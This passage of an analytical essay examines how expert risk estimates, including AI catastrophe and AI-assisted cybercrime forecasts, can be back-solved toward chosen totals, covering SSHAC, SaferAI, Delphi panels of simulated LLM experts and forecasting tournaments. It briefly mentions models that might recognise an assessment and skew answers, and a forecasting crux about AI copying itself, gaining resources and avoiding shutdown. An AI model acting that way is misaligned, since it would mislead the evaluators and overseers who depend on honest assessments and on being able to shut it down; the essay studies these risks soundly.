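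Aspinall and Wadge also report, in the committee's favour, that no hazard had taken the scientists by surprise or exceeded the size or intensity in their scenarios. The volcano had also killed nobody between June 1997 and the time they wrote, although several flows travelled far enough that they could easily have caused casualties without the access restrictions. But they say that few if any of the decisions to move zone boundaries can be linked directly to specific advice from the committee.

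### Back-solving under each system

The Montserrat system at least makes it risky to fit a forecast to a desired total. If an expert says 20% to reach that total when the evidence supports 10%, events will happen less often than forecast in the long run. But an 80% chance of detecting that error, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, would require about 80 independent forecasts. Detecting that someone said 46% instead of 40%, as in the earlier example with Carlsmith's premises, would require about 420. Successive forecasts for one volcano are far from independent, and a significant event can make a forecast obsolete before its year is up. The published check also covers the committee's forecasts, so it can't show which expert adjusted their numbers to fit, and neither can the seed questions.

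Nobody can score an earthquake study against observed shaking at the level that matters most, because such shaking is too rare. If 100 nuclear sites each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exceeding that level, we would expect 0.4 exceedances in 40 years. If the true chance were twice as high, we would expect 0.8. The NRC accepts that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the right range of views, and says that such a test would make the study unnecessary. It relies instead on how the study was conducted and whether the reviewers endorsed it. This fairly answers the complaint that the hazard estimate is unverified, but it gives no evidence that reviewers notice inputs fitted to a chosen answer. Researchers could test this by giving review panels several logic trees, some of which a confederate had tuned to a secret hazard level, and seeing whether the reviewers could identify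 the tuned ones.

Each side has criticised the other's approach. In *Performance-based expert judgement*, presented to a workshop of earthquake specialists, Aspinall (2005) argued for scoring experts, starting from the point that not all experts are equal. In his 2006 chapter, he describes procedures such as SSHAC's as relying on very simple combinations, typically equal weights. He cites a review by Clemen and Robert Winkler which found that interaction-based methods and complicated mathematical methods seemed to do worse than simple mathematical rules. But an equal-weighted average is one of the simplest rules, so this finding gives little support to performance weights.

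NRC objects that classical elicitation assumes experts arrive ready to answer, so that the organiser only has to extract what they know. In a SSHAC study, experts are supposed to learn from the data, from one another and from the hazard feedback. But the Montserrat scientists also debated the evidence before giving numbers. The main disagreement is about whether people should see the total while they can still change the inputs. SSHAC studies allow this, which exposes mistakes in the model but also gives the team its best opportunity to back-solve.

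The National Research Council panel raised a different criticism in 1995, while SSHAC was still drafting its report. It wrote that NRC wanted a single, fully prescribed method, while SSHAC was trying to write a general one. In its final review, the National Research Council said the report made substantial contributions. NRC has since added more detailed instructions, including the minimum steps for a study to qualify as SSHAC. These instructions help against back-solving, because a team that can choose its procedure after seeing the calculated hazard could also adjust the procedure to change the result.

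### What would carry over to AI

An AI risk study could adopt SSHAC's division of labour without new data. People with well-known views on AI catastrophe could argue for their models as proponents, while others set the probabilities and a review panel observed. It would be difficult to find enough evaluators who know the subject and haven't already announced an overall probability of catastrophe. Hiding the early results would accomplish less than it does for earthquakes, because the evaluators could multiply six probabilities themselves. The combined logic tree for one Swiss earthquake study had 10²⁶ combinations of branches, so its experts needed an analyst to calculate the result.

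Peer review of the inputs would also be weaker for AI risk. A reviewer can compare a ground-motion model with recordings of earthquakes, and a recurrence rate with a catalogue of past ones. But the reviewer would have only arguments to examine when checking the probability that AI systems permanently disempower humanity once they have caused a trillion dollars of damage. A well-written justification could therefore pass even if its author had chosen the number first.

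The Montserrat forecasting record depended on assessing similar scenarios for the same volcano and seeing new outcomes every year. The scientists also had data on events that Soufrière Hills had never produced. In 1997 they considered an eruption 250 times larger than its biggest explosion up to then. Eruptions of that size happen about once every 25 years among some 1,500 volcanoes, or once in 37,500 years for an average volcano. Many of the scientists thought Soufrière Hills was less likely than average to have one, for physical reasons such as its magma containing far more crystals than is usual in large explosive eruptions. They could start from the average rate and adjust it, but AI risk forecasters have no comparable count of past events.

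## Delphi-style studies of AI risk

Cybercrime is one area where people who estimate AI risk have past events to count. Law enforcement agencies and security companies publish figures on attacks and losses, although victims often don't report either. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, started with cybercrime when it developed a general method for estimating how much harm AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (December 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

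### SaferAI's six steps

1. Analysts choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Cybercrime offers hundreds of combinations, which SaferAI cut to nine.
2. They split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. They estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, and an outside expert reviews the figures.
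4. They pick benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, to represent what an AI system can do. SaferAI used Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer simulation combines the experts' answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

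The factors mostly multiply. Suppose ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is then 10 × 200 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100 million a year.

In the fifth step, an expert might judge how likely a criminal group is to develop a piece of malware if a certain benchmark task is the hardest one its AI system can solve. The expert assumes the system solves this task more than 90% of the time, solves all easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. Experts therefore don't have to forecast how fast AI will improve, just as the glaciologists didn't have to forecast emissions.

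These conditions also make it less likely that an expert starts with a target estimate in mind. Many people have a number in mind for AI catastrophe, but hardly anyone has one for the yearly cost of ransomware at small businesses once AI can solve a particular hacking puzzle. An expert may well have a view on whether AI will double that cost or multiply it by ten, though, and anyone who knows the baseline can turn that view into a target.

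### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They judged only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The scenario had ten factors, each to be judged at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make. IDEA requires four numbers per estimate, or 200 in total, plus written reasons. The experts went through this process twice, with an online discussion led by superforecasters in between. To reduce the work, SaferAI didn't ask about any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

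Murray and colleagues found a few odd answers. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline for a factor and gave a figure a third as large, even though AI was supposed to be helping the attackers. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of capability. A tired expert might understandably settle on one multiplier for AI's effect and apply it everywhere, which could produce a large total even if the expert wasn't aiming for one.

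The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. Quantities have no upper limit, so they are the easiest inputs to use for back-solving. An expert who wants to double the damage estimate can double the number of attackers, and colleagues whose own answers vary widely will struggle to say why that's wrong.

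### One panel that sees the whole model

Each expert saw the full risk model before estimating anything. SaferAI wanted to give them as much context as it could, and they needed some of it because each step's probability assumes that the previous step succeeded. The same experts then judged every factor. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts make many of the estimates better when they have already made the others. It also warns that experts who judge narrow parts may each picture a different attack, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could actually happen.

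Those are good reasons, but this arrangement also gives a panellist everything they need to back-solve. They know all the factors, their baselines and how they combine, and have weeks to work alone with a spreadsheet. In a chain of ten factors that multiply, raising each by 7% roughly doubles the result. The ransomware model is close to such a chain, and nobody is likely to challenge a 7% change. The simulation isn't much of an obstacle either, because as long as it draws an expert's factors independently, the expert can predict its average result by multiplying the factors' averages.

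Each run of the simulation picks one of the nine experts at random, with equal chances, and draws every factor from that expert's answers. This avoids mixing different experts' assumptions about the attack, but it also preserves the total of any expert who chose a total first and adjusted the factors to match. Suppose the answers of eight experts imply damage of $100 million, and the ninth has raised each of ten factors, which are multiplied together, by the same proportion to reach $1 billion. The average across the simulation is $200 million. If the analyst had averaged each factor across the panel before multiplying, the result would have been about $133 million.

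The median would hardly move. The nine experts' separate totals are easy to calculate, and publishing them would show readers how much one person affects the average. In the real ransomware panel, the average was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values was pulling it up. Either one expert aiming for a target or honest uncertainty about rare, very costly attacks could cause that.

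### Three altered estimates

Planting fitted inputs is a direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. SaferAI tried this on a small scale with one of its cybersecurity reviewers. It replaced three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent him the model. The table gives the central value for each.

| Step of the attack | Original | Altered | Reviewer's response |
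|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | "a little high, too" |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Not "a significant blocker" |

The reviewer objected to all three altered estimates, in the right direction each time. SaferAI concluded that its review process works as planned, at least for cybercrime, but one reviewer is weak evidence for that. A reviewer who catches only 37% of altered estimates would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. SaferAI had also warned him that the scenario might contain falsified values, so he was probably more suspicious than usual. It published his comments on only the three altered estimates. If he also thought that most of the nine genuine ones were a little high, his objections do little to show that he could tell the two kinds apart.

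Someone carefully working backwards from a chosen answer would make smaller changes than these, all pushing the total in the same direction. The smallest change here raised an estimate by a factor of 1.29, and the reviewer said only that the estimate felt a little high. It would be more informative to give 20 reviewers copies of the same model without a warning, with five of the inputs raised by 14% in half of the copies.

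### 272 experts and no total

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 experts, 24 kinds of AI risk and three rounds in late 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided their probability for the next five years among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. On separate scales from 1 to 5, they rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and how responsible each group was for dealing with the risk.

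Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, lists ten areas of harm that the experts had to consider together. Two experts could therefore give the same probability while one was thinking about deaths and the other about money.

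The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new safeguards were introduced. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming pragmatic safeguards, the experts put both at about 12% and still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible.

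Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Leaving out the total makes the study less useful to readers who want one, but it also keeps experts from choosing their answers to produce a particular total.

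Experts can still push individual ratings toward the result they want. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, so an expert who wants a risk regulated has a reason to answer above 10%. The average estimate for false information was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. That interval reflects differences among the experts who answered, so a bias they all shared would shift the whole interval. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% only as a reference level, and acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

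Experts saw other people's answers and reasons between rounds, but the main results don't show how far they then changed their own answers. The results do show where experts reached "consensus" on vulnerability and responsibility, which only means that 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median. If the median is 4 on a five-point scale, answers of 3, 4 and 5 all count as agreement. The panel might also have agreed that closely before the first exchange. If the public dataset keeps the rounds separate, anyone could check whether ratings moved towards the numbers the experts had seen.

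The study also asked everyone directly which three risks worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that list but twentieth by rated severity. Part of the gap may exist because only participants with relevant expertise rated severity. Saeri and colleagues published both rankings without adjusting them to match, which is also the right way to treat a direct estimate that conflicts with its inputs.

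### Panels of simulated experts

Few organisations can find nine specialists willing to give 400 numbers each, so SaferAI also tried language models. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked each simulated expert for estimates. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and in some cases the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. SaferAI used only simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, with one human expert checking for implausible values. It advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

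The simulated experts sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, which contradicts the assumption that the more capable system can do everything the weaker one can. The humans' total rose steadily with capability. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the humans saw all the benchmark tasks at once and felt their answers ought to rise. If that's right, some of the humans' consistency came from the way SaferAI laid out the questions, and experts who can see the total could similarly adjust their inputs to make them look consistent.

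Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. (Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's cybercrime report.) Each panel had five simulated experts, and in the Delphi studies another model facilitated. Lorenz and Fritz began with questions that have known answers, by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asking the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

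When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels lost most of their skill at estimating scores, so they had been using what they knew about the agents. They weren't just reciting scores, at least on Cybench, where the same models were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall the scores from memory. The panels' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Placing an AI agent among others with known scores is also much easier than judging whether a criminal will get past a defender who adapts.

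Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies. In an earlier SaferAI study of malware, two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not on counts. From a baseline of 10 attackers, the median estimate at the highest AI capability rose to 30 for the humans, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. An analyst could therefore raise the estimated damage about sixfold just by switching from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1.

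Adding simulated experts that run on the same model doesn't add much diversity. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart, and after the facilitator's feedback the gap was 0.5 points. Answers from the same persona on different models were still 4.4 points apart. A panel of five personas on one model is therefore not far from one expert answering five times, and any target the model had learned would probably affect all five answers.

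### A starting number in the reasoning traces

One ransomware question concerned the average ransom. The worksheet gave two baseline figures, a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which made their estimates far too low for the question the researchers meant to ask.

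The Opus panel's written reasons never mentioned $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the number only in its reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers. So a written rationale can leave out the number an estimate started from even when nobody is hiding anything. Human experts leave no such record of their reasoning, though the traces may not record everything that shaped an answer.

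The next round made the results worse. One Opus panellist had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. After seeing a summary giving the panel's average as $254,000, it cut its answer to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Humans also moved towards their panel's average on the ransomware scenario. The spread of their answers fell by about a quarter between rounds by Lorenz and Fritz's measure, but under 1% of their written reasons mentioned the panel's average or its feedback, so experts who adopt a colleague's number are unlikely to mention it.

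### Could separate model runs prevent tuning?

SaferAI prompts a model about one step of the attack at a time. The prompt describes the scenario, the step and a benchmark task, but leaves out the total and the model's answers about other steps. A model that answers each question in a fresh session can't raise one input to make up for another. Human panels could do something similar only by recruiting different people for every input.

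Lorenz and Fritz let their simulated experts remember earlier answers, because the human experts could. They treat this as the analyst's choice between consistent answers and independent ones. Running the same panel with and without this memory would show how much earlier answers affect later ones, and would be much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of AI experts.

A fresh session doesn't erase what a model learned in training, though. Carlsmith's credences are public, so a model asked about his premises might recognise them and recall that they multiply to 5%. The third study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation, is mildly reassuring. It came out before the models' training ended, yet for 2050 under the warmer scenario both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human figure of 120 mm. They weren't repeating the published answer, though they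 may have been influenced by another projection.

Nobody appears to have checked this for AI catastrophe. An analyst could first ask a model to state Carlsmith's six credences from memory, then ask it in separate sessions to estimate the probability of reworded versions of his premises. If the model can reproduce the credences and its own estimates are close to them, the agreement would be poor evidence that 5% is right. Separate sessions also can't remove a general lean towards alarm or reassurance, which would bias every estimate in the same direction.

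Cheap simulated panels also make it easier for an analyst to work backwards from a chosen answer. The GPT-5.1 version of the ransomware study cost $11 and took 11 minutes, so someone could try 20 wordings in an afternoon for about $220 and publish the one with the most convenient total. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ransom question after their panels disagreed with the humans, and the new answers were much closer to the humans' answers. The question was ambiguous, so they were right to fix it, but like the physicists who look for mistakes only when a result seems wrong, they might not have noticed the ambiguity if the numbers had matched. They also looked into the disagreement about the number of attackers, found nothing in the written reasons to explain it, and left those estimates alone. To rule out selective rerunning, an analyst would have to register the model, the wording and the number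 of runs in advance, and publish every result.

### What practitioners consider unresolved

Jackson and colleagues drew up their list of open problems after a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of the report's writers work at SaferAI, but the report doesn't treat SaferAI's method as settled. The participants couldn't agree on who should supply the estimates. Few people know both AI and the relevant field, and it isn't clear that superforecasters can judge a technical step in a cyberattack. Some participants worried about using simulated experts because the approach is new and has little empirical support. Jackson and colleagues add that a language model would be estimating the danger from systems much like itself, and that more capable models might recognise when they are part of an assessment and skew their answers.

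Dependence between inputs is another unsolved problem. Most current AI risk models assume that inputs are independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Asking experts about all 45 pairs would add greatly to a workload that is already too heavy for most panels, and would give anyone working backwards from a chosen answer 45 more numbers to adjust.

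Participants also had no agreed way to validate a model of catastrophes that haven't happened. They suggested checking parts of it against uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI's help. SaferAI hopes to register predictions for such studies in advance. An expert who inflated an input to reach a total would then risk being shown wrong by the results. Participants also wanted a record of the assumptions and evidence behind each input, so that analysts know what to update. Dated entries would also show which inputs someone changed after seeing a total.

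Back-solving isn't on the list, though Jackson and colleagues expect AI companies to face strong incentives to present their risks as low. They recommend that whoever helps a company build its risk model shouldn't also audit it. They also suggest that agreement between two models on how to rank the possible safeguards may matter more than agreement on the total. Back-solving doesn't always change this ranking. If an expert raises every factor by 7%, their order of importance stays the same, but putting the whole change into a single factor could lead to money being spent on the wrong safeguard.

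## Whether short-term accuracy can vouch for long-term AI risk estimates

Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe yet, but the dates for many forecasts of AI progress have passed. An analyst could treat those forecasts as seed questions and give more weight to the risk estimates of people who did well on them. This would help only if people who disagree about catastrophe also answered the seed questions differently, and if those who answered them accurately were more likely to be right about catastrophe. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers the best data on both conditions, because the same people made short-range and long-range forecasts.

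### The tournament and its gap

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, about 30 of them in AI. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute describes four stages. Forecasters first answered alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and finally asked each team to look at the other teams' forecasts. People could revise their numbers at every stage and had to explain them, which produced about five million words of argument.

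Every participant estimated the main risks to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. For questions about the years after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

After months of debate, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%). According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the ratio was smaller for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period (12% against 2.1%). The two groups gave almost the same estimate for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes (about 0.004%), so the experts weren't simply more alarmed about everything.

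The AI experts also disagreed with each other. The middle half of their extinction estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, as Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

The format may have limited how much people learned from each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates, and another wanted to set up calls. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

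### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

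The groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, exam questions across many subjects, and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
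| Score on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If an analyst treated each group as a single forecaster and the four results as independent, a simple comparison of probabilities (not the Classical Model's formula) would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Averaging the two groups' median extinction estimates with those weights gives almost exactly the experts' 3%, whereas equal weights give 1.7%.

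The results weren't independent, though. Language models improved faster than expected, and that probably affected all four questions, as the worldwide surge in terrorism did in Calleo's example. If the four results should count as one, the odds fall to about 3 to 1 and the weighted average to 2.3%.

Other seed questions would favour other forecasters. On the two climate questions the institute highlights, the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air, both groups expected too much progress, and the superforecasters' medians were closer. Many other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, so anyone who habitually predicts that nothing will happen would score well on them. An analyst who knows how each group did can therefore work backwards from a preferred risk estimate by choosing the seeds. Seeds on AI benchmarks pull the pooled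 risk towards 3%, and seeds on rare disasters would probably lower it.

The institute also checked whether more accurate individuals gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would almost certainly have been detected, but with the 29 AI experts who estimated extinction risk, the chance is only about one in three. A few dozen questions also give an imprecise measure of skill, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The scores seem to combine all the topics, which could hide a link specific to AI.

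If accuracy is unrelated to risk estimates, performance weights won't raise or lower the combined estimate on average, but they can make it erratic, because one or two people often get nearly all the weight. If all the weight went to one AI expert whose seed score was unrelated to their view of extinction, the published estimate would have an even chance of falling outside the range from 0.25% to 12%.

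### Progress and harm

Seed weights based on the four AI results would favour experts over superforecasters, but they would also favour any forecaster who always guessed high, since that forecaster would have looked skilled on all four.

A risk estimate depends on more than AI progress. In Carlsmith's argument, a benchmark result is mainly evidence about the first premise, that the systems will become feasible. It provides little evidence about whether people could stop such systems from seizing power, the question on which the superforecasters in the Good Judgment review disagreed with him most.

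In a survey after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to making this distinction by asking people to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070.

| Chance of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no supposition | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

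Telling both groups that the technology will arrive removes little of their disagreement, so accurate forecasts of its arrival can't settle most of it. Extending the time horizon by a century reduces it much more. The exact ratios are uncertain because the later survey's wording on extinction was looser and only about 23 AI experts answered.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about harm directly in May and June 2026 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

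Suppose a forecaster accepts a risk of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, a very large correction, would move the total risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. Someone who had badly underestimated AI would have good reason to make that change. But the correction doesn't test the 2% or the 10%, and a forecaster who wanted to keep the old total could lower either of them to compensate.

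Seed questions about harm would be more relevant than seed questions about progress, and the panel's survey contains some. The experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. Their chances for 2031 are therefore roughly 16% and 18%, which are so close that either outcome will barely distinguish the two groups. The event is also millions of times smaller than the disasters they disagree about.

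The panel's cybercrime forecasts would suit the Classical Model better, because experts can give ranges for them and the FBI publishes reported losses every year. The experts' median forecasts of 2031 losses were $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. An analyst could score only the forecast for the scenario that occurred, and a good score would show that the expert understands fraud. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, even on ordinary subjects.

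### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In a smaller project in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what explained the gap. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it, all of them experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

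The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, though many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their numbers. When one of the best cruxes resolves in 2030, the institute expects the answer to close only about one point of the remaining gap of roughly 20.

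That crux was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. For those numbers to be coherent, their estimate must fall to about 0.09% if it doesn't happen, so the sceptics were about 99% sure that they would hardly have to change it.

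The concerned group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a population collapse or very low well-being within a thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

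Fixed targets could explain why the totals moved so little. Someone who arrived with 0.1% or 25% in mind could concede a point about one step and offset that by becoming more confident about another. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues favour a related explanation, that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they won't soon face embarrassment for being wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. That pattern fits the explanation, but a sincere belief that AI will look fairly ordinary until it overtakes people could also produce it.

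Experts may also disagree because they have different evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because reading the arguments worried people or because worried people were more inclined to read them. In the 2023 project, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, which makes a simple lack of information a less likely explanation. They may still have had different evidence of a kind that is hard to put in writing, such as years of experience with AI systems or with failed predictions.

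The institute attributes much of the gap to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the project's summary suggested that this willingness might not be a matter of temperament, since anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past.

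The data can't separate these explanations because each predicts that the totals won't change. The institute also chose the two groups for their opposing views, so the groups differed in their colleagues, reading and assumptions all at once. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could mean either that people sensibly treat trusted colleagues' views as evidence or that they hold whatever total their circle holds.

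To check whether participants were working backwards from a fixed total, the organisers would need dated estimates of each step as well as the total. If participants kept revising the steps in ways that left the total unchanged, back-solving would explain this better than a stable view of the world.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also state in advance how particular events would change their estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find the most useful events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and then for plausible earlier events that would change that probability a lot. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event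 did or did not happen.

Suppose a forecaster gives a warning event a 20% chance by 2030, and puts extinction at 4% if the event happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall extinction estimate must then be 0.20 × 4% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 1.2%. A question is useful if its answer is uncertain and would change that estimate substantially. McCaslin and colleagues measured this as value of information, the change in belief a forecaster expects from learning the answer, and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum any question could provide.

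Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = .025). This is a weak comparison, because nobody had written the platform questions to predict extinction. One of the best new questions asked whether by 2030 AI systems would shut many people in some country out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or the internet for months or longer. It scored 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. So even a very good question was expected to leave most of the uncertainty unresolved, and that result is based on eight people from the sceptical side of the debate.

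A forecaster can still work backwards from a chosen total when first filling in a tree, but publishing the tree makes that total harder to defend later. Setting aside anything else they have learned by 2030, the forecaster in the example should then move from 1.2% to either 4% or 0.5%. If they still say 1.2%, readers can ask why. McCaslin and colleagues propose following up in 2030 to see whether people update as they said they would. This would be one of the few direct tests of whether a forecaster's total changes when its inputs do.

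### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser score forecasts without waiting for 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which the organiser randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into two teams and scores each team on how well it predicts the other's median. If forecasters can't communicate across teams and expect the other team to work hard, their best strategy should be to work out the true answer, because careful people on the other team will probably find it too.

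Karger and his co-authors recognise that the method works only if the organiser removes easier ways to score well, such as colluding or making an obvious guess that everyone can predict. They suggest pairing questions that won't resolve for decades with questions that resolve sooner, and trusting the method only where its scores also track real outcomes. The method has done well in short-range tests, including one Karger described that used members of the public.

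The method can reward teams for reporting a published total, even if they don't collude. Suppose both teams know that superforecasters' last median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. A forecaster who has found a good argument for 3% should still predict something close to 0.38%, unless the other team is likely to have found the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection, calling the published medians a "focal point" that could narrow the range of future estimates without any new evidence.

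Tournament participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so nobody had to misstate a belief to score well. But they also had no direct scoring incentive to report their beliefs carefully.

Using the scores as weights would have changed the results greatly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the five AI experts in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring had a median extinction estimate of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top superforecasters' median was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. Weighting by reciprocal scores would therefore favour low estimates, whereas weighting by AI benchmarks would favour the experts' higher ones.

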